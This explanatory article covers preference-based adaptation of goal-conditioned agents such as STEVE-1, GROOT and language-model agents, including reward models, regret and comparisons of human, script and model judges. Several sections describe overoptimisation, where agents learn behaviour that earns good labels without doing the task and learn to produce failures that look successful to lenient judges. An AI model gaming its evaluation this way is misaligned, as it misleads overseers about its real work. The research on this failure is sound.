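# Adapting goal-conditioned agents with preferences over trajectories, and how an imperfect preference signal is exploited

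## Goal-conditioned agents and preferences over trajectories

A goal-conditioned agent is a program that chooses its actions according to a goal someone gives it, which can be a sentence, a picture of the desired result, or a video of the task. The same agent can chop a tree or hunt a sheep, depending on the goal. After the main training, developers can adapt the agent by letting it run many times, marking which runs went better, and training it to make runs like those more likely. They don't have to score individual actions or write a formula for success. But the marks only approximate what the developers want, so training can push the agent towards behaviour that earns good marks without doing the task. Research on the method and this failure covers video-game agents, robots, and language-model agents that operate software.

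### States, actions and goals

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting over time. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$; in the game Minecraft the state includes the terrain, the agent's position and the contents of its inventory. The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as a key press or a mouse movement, and the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A trajectory is the full record of one run, every state and action from start to end:

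$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T).$$

In the textbook setting, the environment also gives a numerical reward $r_t$ at each step. The return of a run is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds only 0.35 to the return. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

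A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes a goal $g$ as a second input, and the reward also depends on $g$. In *Planning to Practice*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm whose goal was an image of the final scene, such as an open drawer. A network turned the current scene and the goal image into vectors. The reward was 0 at each step where the two vectors were within a small distance of each other, and −1 otherwise. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps spent away from the goal, so the best policy gets there soonest. In one task, a can blocked the drawer and the arm had to slide it away first. The reward did not depend on how roughly the arm handled the can.

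### Two Minecraft agents

Two agents that play Minecraft from screen pixels serve as examples. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, started from VPT, a model that had learned to imitate human play from 70,000 hours of video but took no instructions. To give it goals, they used MineCLIP, a separate model that encodes text and 16-frame clips as vectors, with matching clips and descriptions close together. They then relabelled recorded play in hindsight. They picked a later moment in a recording, encoded the 16 frames ending there, and used that vector as the goal for the steps leading up to it, as if the player had been trying to reach it. Fine-tuning VPT on this data taught it which actions lead to which outcomes.

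This kind of vector is a latent goal, the form in which the policy receives a text, image or video goal. A user of STEVE-1 can supply either a short video or text. MineCLIP encodes a video directly. For text, a small extra network predicts the vector of a matching video, and the policy uses that prediction as its goal.

GROOT, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), takes only a video as its goal. They argued for video because a picture of a finished house does not show how to build one, and text goals require huge numbers of recordings with detailed descriptions. An encoder compresses the reference video into a latent goal, which the policy receives at every step. The team trained both parts together on gameplay without text labels. The encoder summarised a clip, and the policy had to reproduce the clip's actions from the summary. The successor, *GROOT-2* (2024), also accepts text and target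 returns.

Both agents are competent but limited. STEVE-1 completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks, although it built a tower only when prompted first to gather dirt and then to build. Cai and colleagues ranked GROOT by having ten players compare pairs of videos from different agents on 30 tasks. After 1,500 comparisons, GROOT was rated 150 Elo points above the best earlier agent, which means it would win about 70% of their pairings, but it was still far below experienced human players.

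### Why a good prompt is hard to find

Such an agent's performance depends heavily on how someone words or shows the goal. Lifshitz and colleagues tried several prompts to make STEVE-1 collect dirt. "Get dirt" yielded 9.2 blocks on average. A rambling prompt that repeated the request five times ("get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt" and so on) yielded 26.7, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Few people would try the longer prompt first, and the team called prompt engineering unintuitive and time-consuming.

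Video goals can be ambiguous because a video shows more than the person intends as the goal. The clip used for "build a tower" happened to show a tower made of wooden logs, and after enough training STEVE-1 responded to it by collecting logs. GROOT's designers acknowledged the same ambiguity. *Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) found that GROOT's success at collecting wood varied considerably with the choice of reference video.

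Newer robot policies still have this problem. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models trained on images and text. In simulation, one of them, π0.5, turned on a stove in 100% of runs when told to "switch on the stove" but in only 2% when the instruction called the stove a "hot plate". It succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". A simple rule for wording does not help either, since describing an eggplant as "purple" raised the success of the other model, π0, by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

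They also searched for the best wording of each task by having a model propose 16 rephrasings in each of three rounds and scoring each one in simulation. With the standard instructions, π0 scored 21 points lower on tasks with new words than on tasks with familiar vocabulary. The best wordings cut this gap to 3 points, so much of π0's apparent inability on new tasks came from how the instructions were phrased. When 37 people described the same tasks in their own words, π0 succeeded in 23% of runs.

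Those swings are extremes that Watts and Cui went looking for, and they did not correct their significance tests for the number of pairs they tried. Chance cannot produce a gap of 94 points over 50 runs per wording, but it may well account for some of the small ones. Other work gives a more mixed picture:

- *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran several robot policies on paraphrased instructions and found success rates from 51% to 82%, a much wider spread than on the original wording.
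- *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) compared two equivalent ways of describing where an object should go. One led to a stable placement 12.2 percentage points more often across three models, yet in one scene the effects on different tasks ran in opposite directions and cancelled.
- *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found π0.5 and a second model comparatively insensitive to abstract rephrasing, though both reacted strongly to words of direction and to an empty instruction.

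The choice of tasks may partly explain why the last result seems to contradict π0.5's failure on "hot plate". Watts and Cui found that convoluted phrasing cut π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks from its fine-tuning data. On other tasks it scored about 50% regardless of phrasing, but this consistency isn't evidence of understanding, since it possibly arose because the model made little use of the words.

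When a prompt fails, adaptation depends on whether the agent already has the skill. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives direct evidence that it sometimes does. When a robot policy was run on a paraphrased instruction, replacing a single internal feature just before the last stage where instruction and action meet raised success from 60% to 96%. The language part of the model had preserved the information about the task, but the action part had mishandled it. If the agent has the skill, a developer may be able to improve it by adjusting the goal it receives, and can use training to find the adjustment instead of guessing at phrases. Preference Goal Tuning, by Zhao and colleagues, does this by training the latent goal on runs marked as better or worse.

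### Why people compare runs

Such training needs a way to tell good behaviour from bad. Rewarding each action would give the most detailed signal, but many of the qualities people care about belong to the whole run. Turning left at a tree can be a detour or a shortcut, depending on what comes later. Cai's team had players judge whole attempts at building a snow golem, rather than individual key presses, by how far each run got: no blocks placed, one type of block placed, both types placed, or a finished golem.

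People can also judge runs of a task they can't perform themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used about an hour of human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody could easily demonstrate a backflip with that body, and it was unclear how to write a reward for one, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. The raters watched clips of one to two seconds, not whole runs, and took three to five seconds per answer. In some domains, the team found comparisons easier for people to give than absolute scores, and just as useful for learning. A rater giving absolute scores has to keep a stable scale in mind over hundreds of clips, which comparisons don't require. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, likewise calls preferences or rankings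 more natural to ask for where demonstrations are difficult.

### From comparisons to scores

Training needs numbers, and the usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which its two namesakes published in 1952. It assumes that every trajectory has a hidden score $R(\tau)$ and that the chance of preferring one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

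$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau^1)}}{e^{R(\tau^1)} + e^{R(\tau^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau^1) - R(\tau^2))}}.$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". If two runs have scores of 2 and 1, the probability of preferring the first is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way. One unit of score here corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so GROOT's lead of 150 points corresponds to a score difference of 0.86.

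The model makes a convenient but strict assumption about people. If a rater prefers run A to run B with probability 0.73, and B to C with the same probability, then the rater must prefer A to C with probability 0.88. The model cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that raters stop making mistakes once the difference between runs is large enough, but tired raters still make them. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This correction lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the probability at 0.95, however large the difference.

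### Staying close to the starting point

An agent that has learned from thousands of hours of play can lose much of what it learned if it is carelessly trained on a few hundred labelled runs. Most methods therefore keep a copy of the policy from before adaptation, called the reference policy, and discourage the adapted policy from straying too far from it. When only the latent goal changes, the original latent goal serves the same purpose and is called the reference goal.

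"Far" needs a measure, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In plain words: let the adapted policy act, ask at each step how much more likely it was than the reference to do what it did, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average. Suppose that at a fork the reference goes left or right with equal probability and the adapted policy goes left 90% of the time. The divergence is

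$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Contributions add up over a run, so ten such forks give 3.7. The environment's randomness adds nothing, because both policies face the same environment. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies gives 0.51 for the fork. If the adapted policy does something to which the reference gave zero probability, the divergence is infinite, so the measure strongly discourages behaviour the original agent never showed.

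### Labels and aims

The true objective is what the developers want from the agent. The labels come from a preference signal that only stands in for this objective, and may be human raters, a reward in the game, or another model acting as judge. Suppose a team wants an agent that brings home wood, and labels each pair of runs by preferring the one with the larger number of logs in the inventory at any moment. (Lifshitz's team counted logs this way, though only to evaluate STEVE-1.) The label would favour a run in which the agent goes for trees beside a lava pool, briefly holds ten logs, then falls in and loses everything, over a run in which it gathers eight logs and keeps them.

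This hardly matters as long as the agent seldom goes near lava, since the largest count and the final count agree in almost every pair. But training reinforces whatever behaviour goes with a high label. If the trees by the lava are quick to reach, the agent will visit them more often, and pairs in which the label and the aim disagree will become common. This can happen without the agent intending it. A penalty on KL divergence slows the drift but doesn't correct the label. With enough further training, the count that the labels reward can keep rising while the agent brings home less wood, which researchers call overoptimisation.

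## Comparing whole trajectories, segments or single steps

Before collecting labels, a developer has to decide how much behaviour each label covers. A human or a program can compare two whole trajectories, two segments, or two single actions taken in the same situation. Whole trajectories include the final outcome, which a segment can miss. For example, if an agent gathers ten logs beside a lava pool and then falls in, its behaviour looks excellent in a segment that ends before the fall, but the whole trajectory shows that it brought no logs back.

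Shorter pieces narrow down which behaviour the label refers to, and people can judge them much faster. Christiano's raters, who compared short clips, took roughly four seconds per answer, which works out to about 900 comparisons an hour. A rater who watches two one-minute runs one after the other can make at most 30 comparisons an hour.

### One label, many actions

The main drawback of comparing whole trajectories is that it is hard to work out which actions made a run better or worse, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a plate. It grips the cup well and carries it across, but lets go too early, and the cup falls. A rater marks this run as worse than one in which the cup ended up on the plate. Because the label applies to the whole run, training on that pair discourages the good grip as well as the early release.

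Such mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs. Good grips appear more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so training reinforces them on balance. Longer runs require more pairs, because each answer carries at most one bit of information about dozens or thousands of actions.

Labels on single steps avoid this problem, but the labeler has to know what a step is worth, which often depends on what comes later. Segments are a compromise, but they raise the question of how people judge a run when they see only part of it.

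### Partial return and regret

The Bradley–Terry model needs a score for each segment. Most work has used the partial return, the sum of the rewards in the segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret instead, which measures how far the actions in the segment fall short of the best available ones.

To define regret, let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return an agent could still get from state $s$. Without discounting, and in a deterministic environment (one where the same action in the same state always has the same result), the regret of a segment $\sigma$ is

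$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The first term is the most the agent could have earned from the start of the segment. The bracket adds what it earned during the segment to the most it can still earn from the segment's end. A segment has a regret of 0 if every action in it is a best action, and a positive regret otherwise. The model predicts a comparison by putting the difference between the two segments' regrets into the same logistic function as before, so the segment with the lower regret is more likely to be preferred.

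*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the two accounts predict different preferences. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return account predicts an even split between raters.

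For the regrets, say the goal is ten steps away at the start, which makes $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = -10$. After two steps towards it, eight remain, and the regret is $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$. After two steps away, twelve remain, and the regret is $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$. Each wrong step costs two, one for taking it and one for undoing it. The predicted probability of preferring the first segment is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4 - 0)}} \approx 0.98.$$

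A rater who understands the task would probably not choose each option equally often here. The same problem arises whenever rewards arrive late or at a constant rate, as in chess, football or any race to a goal. In another example from the 2022 paper, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping an imminent crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so partial return favours the first. Regret also accounts for how much safer or more dangerous the car's position became.

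### Which account fits people

Knox's team tested this on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who first learned a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost one or two dollars depending on the road surface. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

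The measure of fit was cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that an account gave to the answers people chose. Lower is better, and giving each answer a 50% chance scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to a probability of about 54% for the typical answer under partial return and about 57% under regret, so regret fits better but neither fits closely. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because participants could also answer "same", and no account of this form can score below 0.69 on those pairs.

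A second, more direct check compared pairs with the same difference in partial return. People's answers still correlated (at 0.3 or more) with how much each segment had improved or worsened the van's prospects. That correlation would have been near zero if people had gone only by the rewards inside the segments.

Knox and colleagues also trained agents on the answers. With about 180 answers or more, both the regret and partial return accounts led to near-optimal driving, but with 18 to 90 answers, regret did so more often. The comparison somewhat favoured partial return, because the team had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it. Without that batch, partial return produced agents that did worse than one moving at random.

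These results come from one deterministic map, and the participants had learned the rewards beforehand. The study therefore shows how people turn a known reward into comparisons. It is weaker evidence about raters watching a robot or a Minecraft agent, because they have to decide for themselves what matters and may not recognise the best action.

Later experiments suggest that raters' preferences depend partly on what they think they are being asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026), participants played the same delivery game, but some saw each segment's partial return or regret on screen, some practised calculating one of the two, and others answered a differently worded question. Showing participants one of these measures, or teaching them to calculate it, clearly moved their answers towards it. Asking "Which path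 has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference in the original game.

The training and wording groups had only nine or ten people each, so the small effects are uncertain. One result does agree with the earlier study. After participants moved to a new game, regret fitted untrained people's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained in partial return.

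### What training learns from the wrong account

Most software assumes that people judge by partial return. If they actually judge by regret, the software learns the optimal advantage of each step instead of its reward. The optimal advantage is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one available in that state. In the example with the goal, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the software will learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

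Knox and colleagues show that the mistake does little harm if the program learns these numbers exactly. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves optimally. It also learns faster, because each step's score already includes the long-term consequences. That may explain why methods built on partial return have worked well even though partial return describes people poorly.

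Learned scores are never exact, though. If the best action scores +0.1 in every state along a loop, an agent that maximizes the sum of its scores can collect an unlimited total by circling forever, so it never finishes. If the best action scores −0.1 instead, the agent will end the run as soon as it can, even when continuing would be better.

Knox's team compared agents that added up the scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step, in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds with computer-generated answers. Their results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the direction expected from this reasoning. Including segments that continue past the end of an episode, where nothing more happens and the reward is 0, reduced the error but did not remove it. Some training objectives avoid adding up scores because they are based on regret from the start.

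Even when people do judge by partial return, comparing segments of equal length can't fully determine the reward. Adding the same constant to every step's reward raises both sums equally, so the predicted answers don't change. The program therefore can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1, however many comparisons it gets, although the first makes an agent hurry to the goal and the second makes it stay away. The 2022 paper proves that regret avoids this ambiguity. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues seem to have encountered the problem in practice. People trained to judge by partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers produced poor agents in the original game. Comparing whole runs of different lengths removes this particular ambiguity, because the constant then adds more to the longer run.

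### Why the accounts agree on complete runs

The choice between regret and partial return matters much less for whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment, the two predict exactly the same preferences between runs that begin in the same state and continue until the task is over. The starting value $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ is the same for both runs, so it cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. The end value $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is 0 because no reward can follow the end of the task. The regrets therefore differ only by the rewards collected along the way, which partial return adds up.

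Each condition matters. If one run starts beside a forest and the other in a desert, a rater may give credit for doing well from a poor starting position, which the sum of rewards does not reflect. If a time limit interrupts the runs halfway, the final states still have value, so an agent about to finish should rank above one that is lost.

The two accounts also differ when outcomes depend on chance. A winning lottery ticket gives an excellent outcome, but buying it was still a bad decision. Regret compares the expected value of each action with that of the best one, so it excludes luck, while partial return includes it. People can judge either way, and neither is wrong, but a program built for one kind of judgment will give credit to the wrong action if it receives the other.

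Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, work through such a case. An agent chooses between a safe action, which always earns 0, and a gamble that leads to a good state 10% of the time and to a bad one 90% of the time. On average the gamble is worse. Their small dataset has four comparisons, labelled by outcome:

- A winning gamble beats the safe action, twice.
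- A winning gamble beats a losing one.
- The safe action beats a losing gamble.

The standard method splits the credit for a win between the gamble and the good state that followed. The comparison between two gambles gives no information about whether to gamble, since both runs contain that action. Gambling won two of the other three comparisons, so the program learns to gamble.

This happens because wins are far more common in the labelled pairs than in the world. Hindsight preference learning therefore scores an action partly by what followed it in the segment, so gambling scores well if it led to a win and badly if it led to a loss. To get a single score for the action, the method then averages these scores over the futures that follow it in a large collection of unlabelled runs, where nine gambles in ten end badly. A neural network first compresses each future into a short vector, because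 whole futures are too unwieldy to use directly. The correction fails if the unlabelled runs contain mostly lucky gambles, because the average will then be as misleading as the labels were.

### Combining three sizes for language-model agents

A developer can combine several sizes. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced Hierarchical Preference Learning, which trains language-model agents on whole trajectories, groups of consecutive actions and single steps together. The method uses no human labels. The benchmark scores each finished run, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, supplies successful runs as examples.

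The agent first learns to imitate these examples, and the resulting policy serves as the reference policy. It then produces the worse half of each pair:

- **Trajectory pairs** set a full example against a full attempt by the reference policy that scored lower.
- **Step pairs** start partway through an example. The reference policy chooses a different next action and finishes the task, and training compares the two continuations.
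- **Group pairs** set a stretch of the example, such as walking to a sink and washing an apple there, against an equally long stretch by the reference policy from the same starting point.

A group's estimated value is the average score from five attempts by the reference policy to finish the task from the point where the group ends. If four of the five attempts succeed after the agent washes the apple, the value of washing the apple is 0.8. This is similar to regret because it values a group by the position it leaves the agent in, but it measures how well the reference policy does from there rather than how well the best possible policy would do.

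Five attempts give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If the true chance is 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points. A single action seldom changes the chance of success by that much, but several actions together may well do so. This is the best argument for comparing groups of actions rather than single steps. Training began with short groups whose values differed widely, then moved on to longer groups and smaller differences in value.

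They tested the method with Qwen2.5, an open language model, on household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and database queries (InterCode-SQL). The baselines were ETO, which trains only on trajectory pairs, and IPR, which trains only on step pairs. The table below shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model over three training runs. The last column averages six measures, including three not shown.

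| Training | Chores in new rooms (% success) | Shopping (% success) | Database queries (% success) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.6 | 31.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| Trajectory pairs only (ETO) | 77.9 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Step pairs only (IPR) | 78.1 | 33.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| All three, groups of three steps | 78.6 | 33.8 | 68.2 | 66.3 |
| All three, groups chosen by GPT-4o | 84.1 | 35.2 | 68.5 | 67.3 |

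Finer labels alone made almost no difference to performance on these tasks. The gap between the two baselines' averages is smaller than the variation between training runs. Yet for the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model on the household chores, generating step pairs took about 750,000 calls to the language model, 25 times the 30,000 needed for trajectory pairs.

The combination helped, by about 3.5 points on average with the larger model and 4 with the smaller one. About three quarters of the larger model's gain over step pairs came from household chores. The improvement was one or two points in shopping and database queries. Using GPT-4o to divide the runs into sensible subtasks raised the average by only one point compared with cutting them every three steps.

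It is harder to say how much of this gain comes from the size of the comparisons, because the combined method also gets more training signal than either baseline. When the team removed one kind of pair at a time, performance fell most without the group pairs, which supports their explanation. But when they kept all three kinds and dropped the easy-to-hard ordering, the larger model's average fell from 67.8 to 65.3, so the ordering also accounts for a good part of the gain.

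The comparison of call counts also understates how many calls the method needs. Gao and colleagues list about 221,000 for the version with GPT-4o's groups, but that covers only the group pairs. If the step pairs take as many calls as they did for IPR, the full method needs about a million.

### Splitting a robot's run into stages

Many robot tasks divide naturally into stages. To put a cup on a plate, a robot must reach, grasp, transport and place it, in that order. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses these stages to train vision-language-action models. Fixed rules mark the boundaries between them. Grasping begins when the gripper touches the cup, transport when the cup rises above a small height, and placing when the cup comes within a set distance of the plate. The task counts as done when the robot has released the cup and the cup stays in place.

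Training then compares attempts at the same stage, and only if the previous stage succeeded. In the earlier example, where the robot dropped the cup at the last moment, the failure would count against the placing stage but not against the good grip. The method also measures how well each stage was done, so it can rank two attempts that both succeeded or both failed. For reaching, the attempt with the smaller average distance between gripper and cup over the stage ranks higher.

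Hand-written costs are preference signals too, and this one rewards delay because it averages distance over the trajectory. A gripper that moves from 40 centimetres away from the cup to 20 and then to 0 has an average distance of 20 centimetres. If it also hovers one centimetre from the cup for four steps before touching it, the average falls to about 9, so it gets a better score for taking longer.

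Xu and colleagues report success rates of 98.0% on SimplerEnv and 96.4% on ManiSkill3, two sets of simulated robot tasks. Their pipeline first imitates demonstrations, then trains on stage-level pairs, and finally practises in the simulator with rewards for progress within each stage. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much the stage-level pairs contributed, or whether whole-run pairs would have done nearly as well. Someone also has to write the rules for each kind of task, and the rules need the exact positions of the gripper and object, which a simulator supplies automatically.

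### When to label whole runs

Whole-run labels are better when a step's value shows only at the end of the run. STEVE-1 managed to build a tower only after gathering dirt, and a rater who saw just the digging might mark it down as a distraction. A rater might likewise mark down a language-model agent for spending ten steps reading documentation before it changes any code. Cutting such a run into pieces makes the rater guess what each piece is worth, and the agent is then trained on those guesses as if they were correct.

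Hierarchical Preference Learning replaces the guess with a measurement by finishing the task several times from partway through. This works only if the developer can repeatedly reset the environment to the same state, which is easy in a text simulation but nearly impossible in a real kitchen or on a website where the agent has already placed an order. In those settings, the result of the complete run may be the only reliable evidence.

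How much of a run to compare also depends on what training changes. If training adjusts the whole policy, it has to divide the credit from each label among thousands of separate decisions. Preference Goal Tuning adjusts only the latent goal, a single vector that stays the same throughout a run. Credit assignment is probably a milder problem then, because the developer mainly needs to know which goal led to better runs, rather than which action did.

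## Collecting and labelling pairs of trajectories

Preference Goal Tuning follows a typical procedure for complete runs. Zhao and colleagues encode an initial prompt as a latent goal and run the agent on it about a hundred times. Either people mark the runs as good or bad, or a program ranks them by the game's reward and keeps the highest and lowest. The method randomly pairs good runs with bad ones, trains on those pairs, and reshuffles them for the next pass. The agent then uses the improved goal to generate new runs, and the cycle repeats. Zhao and colleagues saw gains for up to three rounds.

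Labelling only works if the runs differ. The team left out tasks that the agent never completed and tasks that it always completed with the same reward. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, two runs have different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% for an agent that succeeds half the time, but under 10% for one that succeeds one time in twenty. Pairing the same runs in more ways doesn't make up for a shortage of labels. A hundred good and a hundred bad runs can form 10,000 pairs, but one wrongly marked run spoils every pair it appears in.

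### People

Labelling long runs carefully takes people a lot of time. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) collected 1,019 runs of agents operating computers and phones, some of them a hundred steps long. Three annotators independently read every screenshot, thought and action, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The labelling took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run. One reading per run can be enough for a training set, but even that takes far longer than the four seconds Christiano's raters needed for a pair of short clips.

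Human labellers also disagree with each other. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 runs of web agents. A second expert labelled some of the same runs, and the two agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

Human annotators often overlook failures, especially when the record of a run is incomplete. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, asked annotators to judge 106 web runs and then showed them a model judge's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a run had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset's team attributes this to failures the annotators had missed at first, though some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation.

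### Rewards and success checks

Games and simulators often already compute a reward, so ranking runs by it takes almost no extra work. Preference Goal Tuning uses the reward only to order the runs, so its scale doesn't matter, and a developer can use a count of logs or a distance without tuning it. The reward can still measure the wrong thing, as with the agent that briefly held ten logs before falling into lava. Ranking also ignores how much better one run was than another, and that information can be important.

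A success check is a script that tests the result of a run, for instance whether a file exists or a web form holds the right entry. It takes few resources to run, but someone has to write one for each task. Its typical error is to reject good work. On Lù's web runs, 83.8% of the runs that the benchmarks' own checks accepted were real successes, but the checks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts judged successful. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it.

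*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar pattern on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. Two annotators found no failures among the runs the scripts had accepted, but each found more than 30 successes among the rejected runs. In one rejected run, the agent had used shell commands instead of clicking through menus. In another, it had added a spreadsheet column at D, but the script checked only column C.

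Such rejections do the most harm when they affect one way of working more than another. On the WebArena tasks, experts passed 42.3% of the runs by a GPT-4o agent and 33.3% of those by a Qwen2.5-VL agent. The official checks passed 25.6% and 29.5% respectively, which ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher. Preference pairs built from such a check would favour the behaviour that the check accepts.

Models can also write the scripts, which removes most of the labour but adds errors. In *SCALECUA* (2026), model-written checks agreed with human experts on 82.5% of 160 runs.

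### Models as judges

A vision or language model can judge a run without a script for the task. A single pass over all 1,019 of Sun's runs cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or between 4 and 10 cents per run. Some models cost less than $3 for the same pass but made more mistakes.

A judge's false-positive rate, the share of failed runs it accepts, is easy to confuse with its precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Lù and colleagues report that none of their 12 judges exceeded 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge accepted were failures.

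Later studies give false-positive rates:

- *OSReward* tested 27 models, which read the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's thoughts and actions.
- Rosset's team compared its own judge, the Universal Verifier, with older ones, including one from the WebVoyager benchmark.
- Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a judge that can also open files and databases once the agent has finished.
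- *OSCAR* (2026) checked a model judge on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes.

| Judge | Source | Failures accepted (false-positive rate) | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all runs | *OSReward* | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hard runs only | *OSReward* | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o, all runs | *OSReward* | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | Rosset and colleagues | 60% | 12% |
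| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | Rosset and colleagues | 28% | 18% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | Rosset and colleagues | 8% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one reading, desktop tasks | *VeriCUA* | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with access to files, desktop tasks | *VeriCUA* | 13.9% | 28.7% |
| Model judge, robot clips | *OSCAR* | 10% | 34% |

Rows from different sources aren't comparable, because some sets of runs are harder than others. The hard runs in *OSReward* are mostly ones the human annotators disagreed on.

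Most judges in *OSReward* were too lenient. Two thirds of all errors were acceptances of an unfinished task, often after the agent had said it was done. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the selection of screenshots altered only 5–7%, compared with 6–9% when the same judge was run twice on the same input with some randomness in its answers. The judges evidently rely more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots.

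The Universal Verifier reduces this problem by writing its criteria before it is given the run. It then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and trusts them over the agent's claims. The 8% false-positive rate in the table is more reliable than the 1% measured on another set of 140 runs, because Rosset's team used that set while designing the verifier. The verifier also rejects almost a third of real successes.

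The reference labels in *VeriCUA* come from benchmark scripts. Such scripts reject some good runs, so part of the 13.9% may be successes that the judge labelled correctly and the script did not. The judge abstained on 22% of the desktop runs, and the table counts these as rejections. A developer can leave them out of the training data.

### From wrong verdicts to wrong pairs

All these figures concern verdicts on single runs, and their effect on pairs depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed. A judge accepts 18 of those successes and also 20 of the 80 failures, a false-positive rate of 25%. More than half of the accepted runs are then failures. If a program pairs accepted runs with rejected ones at random, the result is:

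- In 46% of pairs, a real success beats a real failure.
- In 51%, both runs failed, and the winner only looked more like a success.
- In about 2%, both succeeded.
- In about 2%, a failure beats a success.

Outright reversals are rare, but half the pairs train the agent to produce failures that look good to the judge. If the agent succeeded 80% of the time, the same judge would accept 72 successes and 5 failures. A lenient judge is therefore most harmful early on, when the agent still fails often.

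### Judging robots

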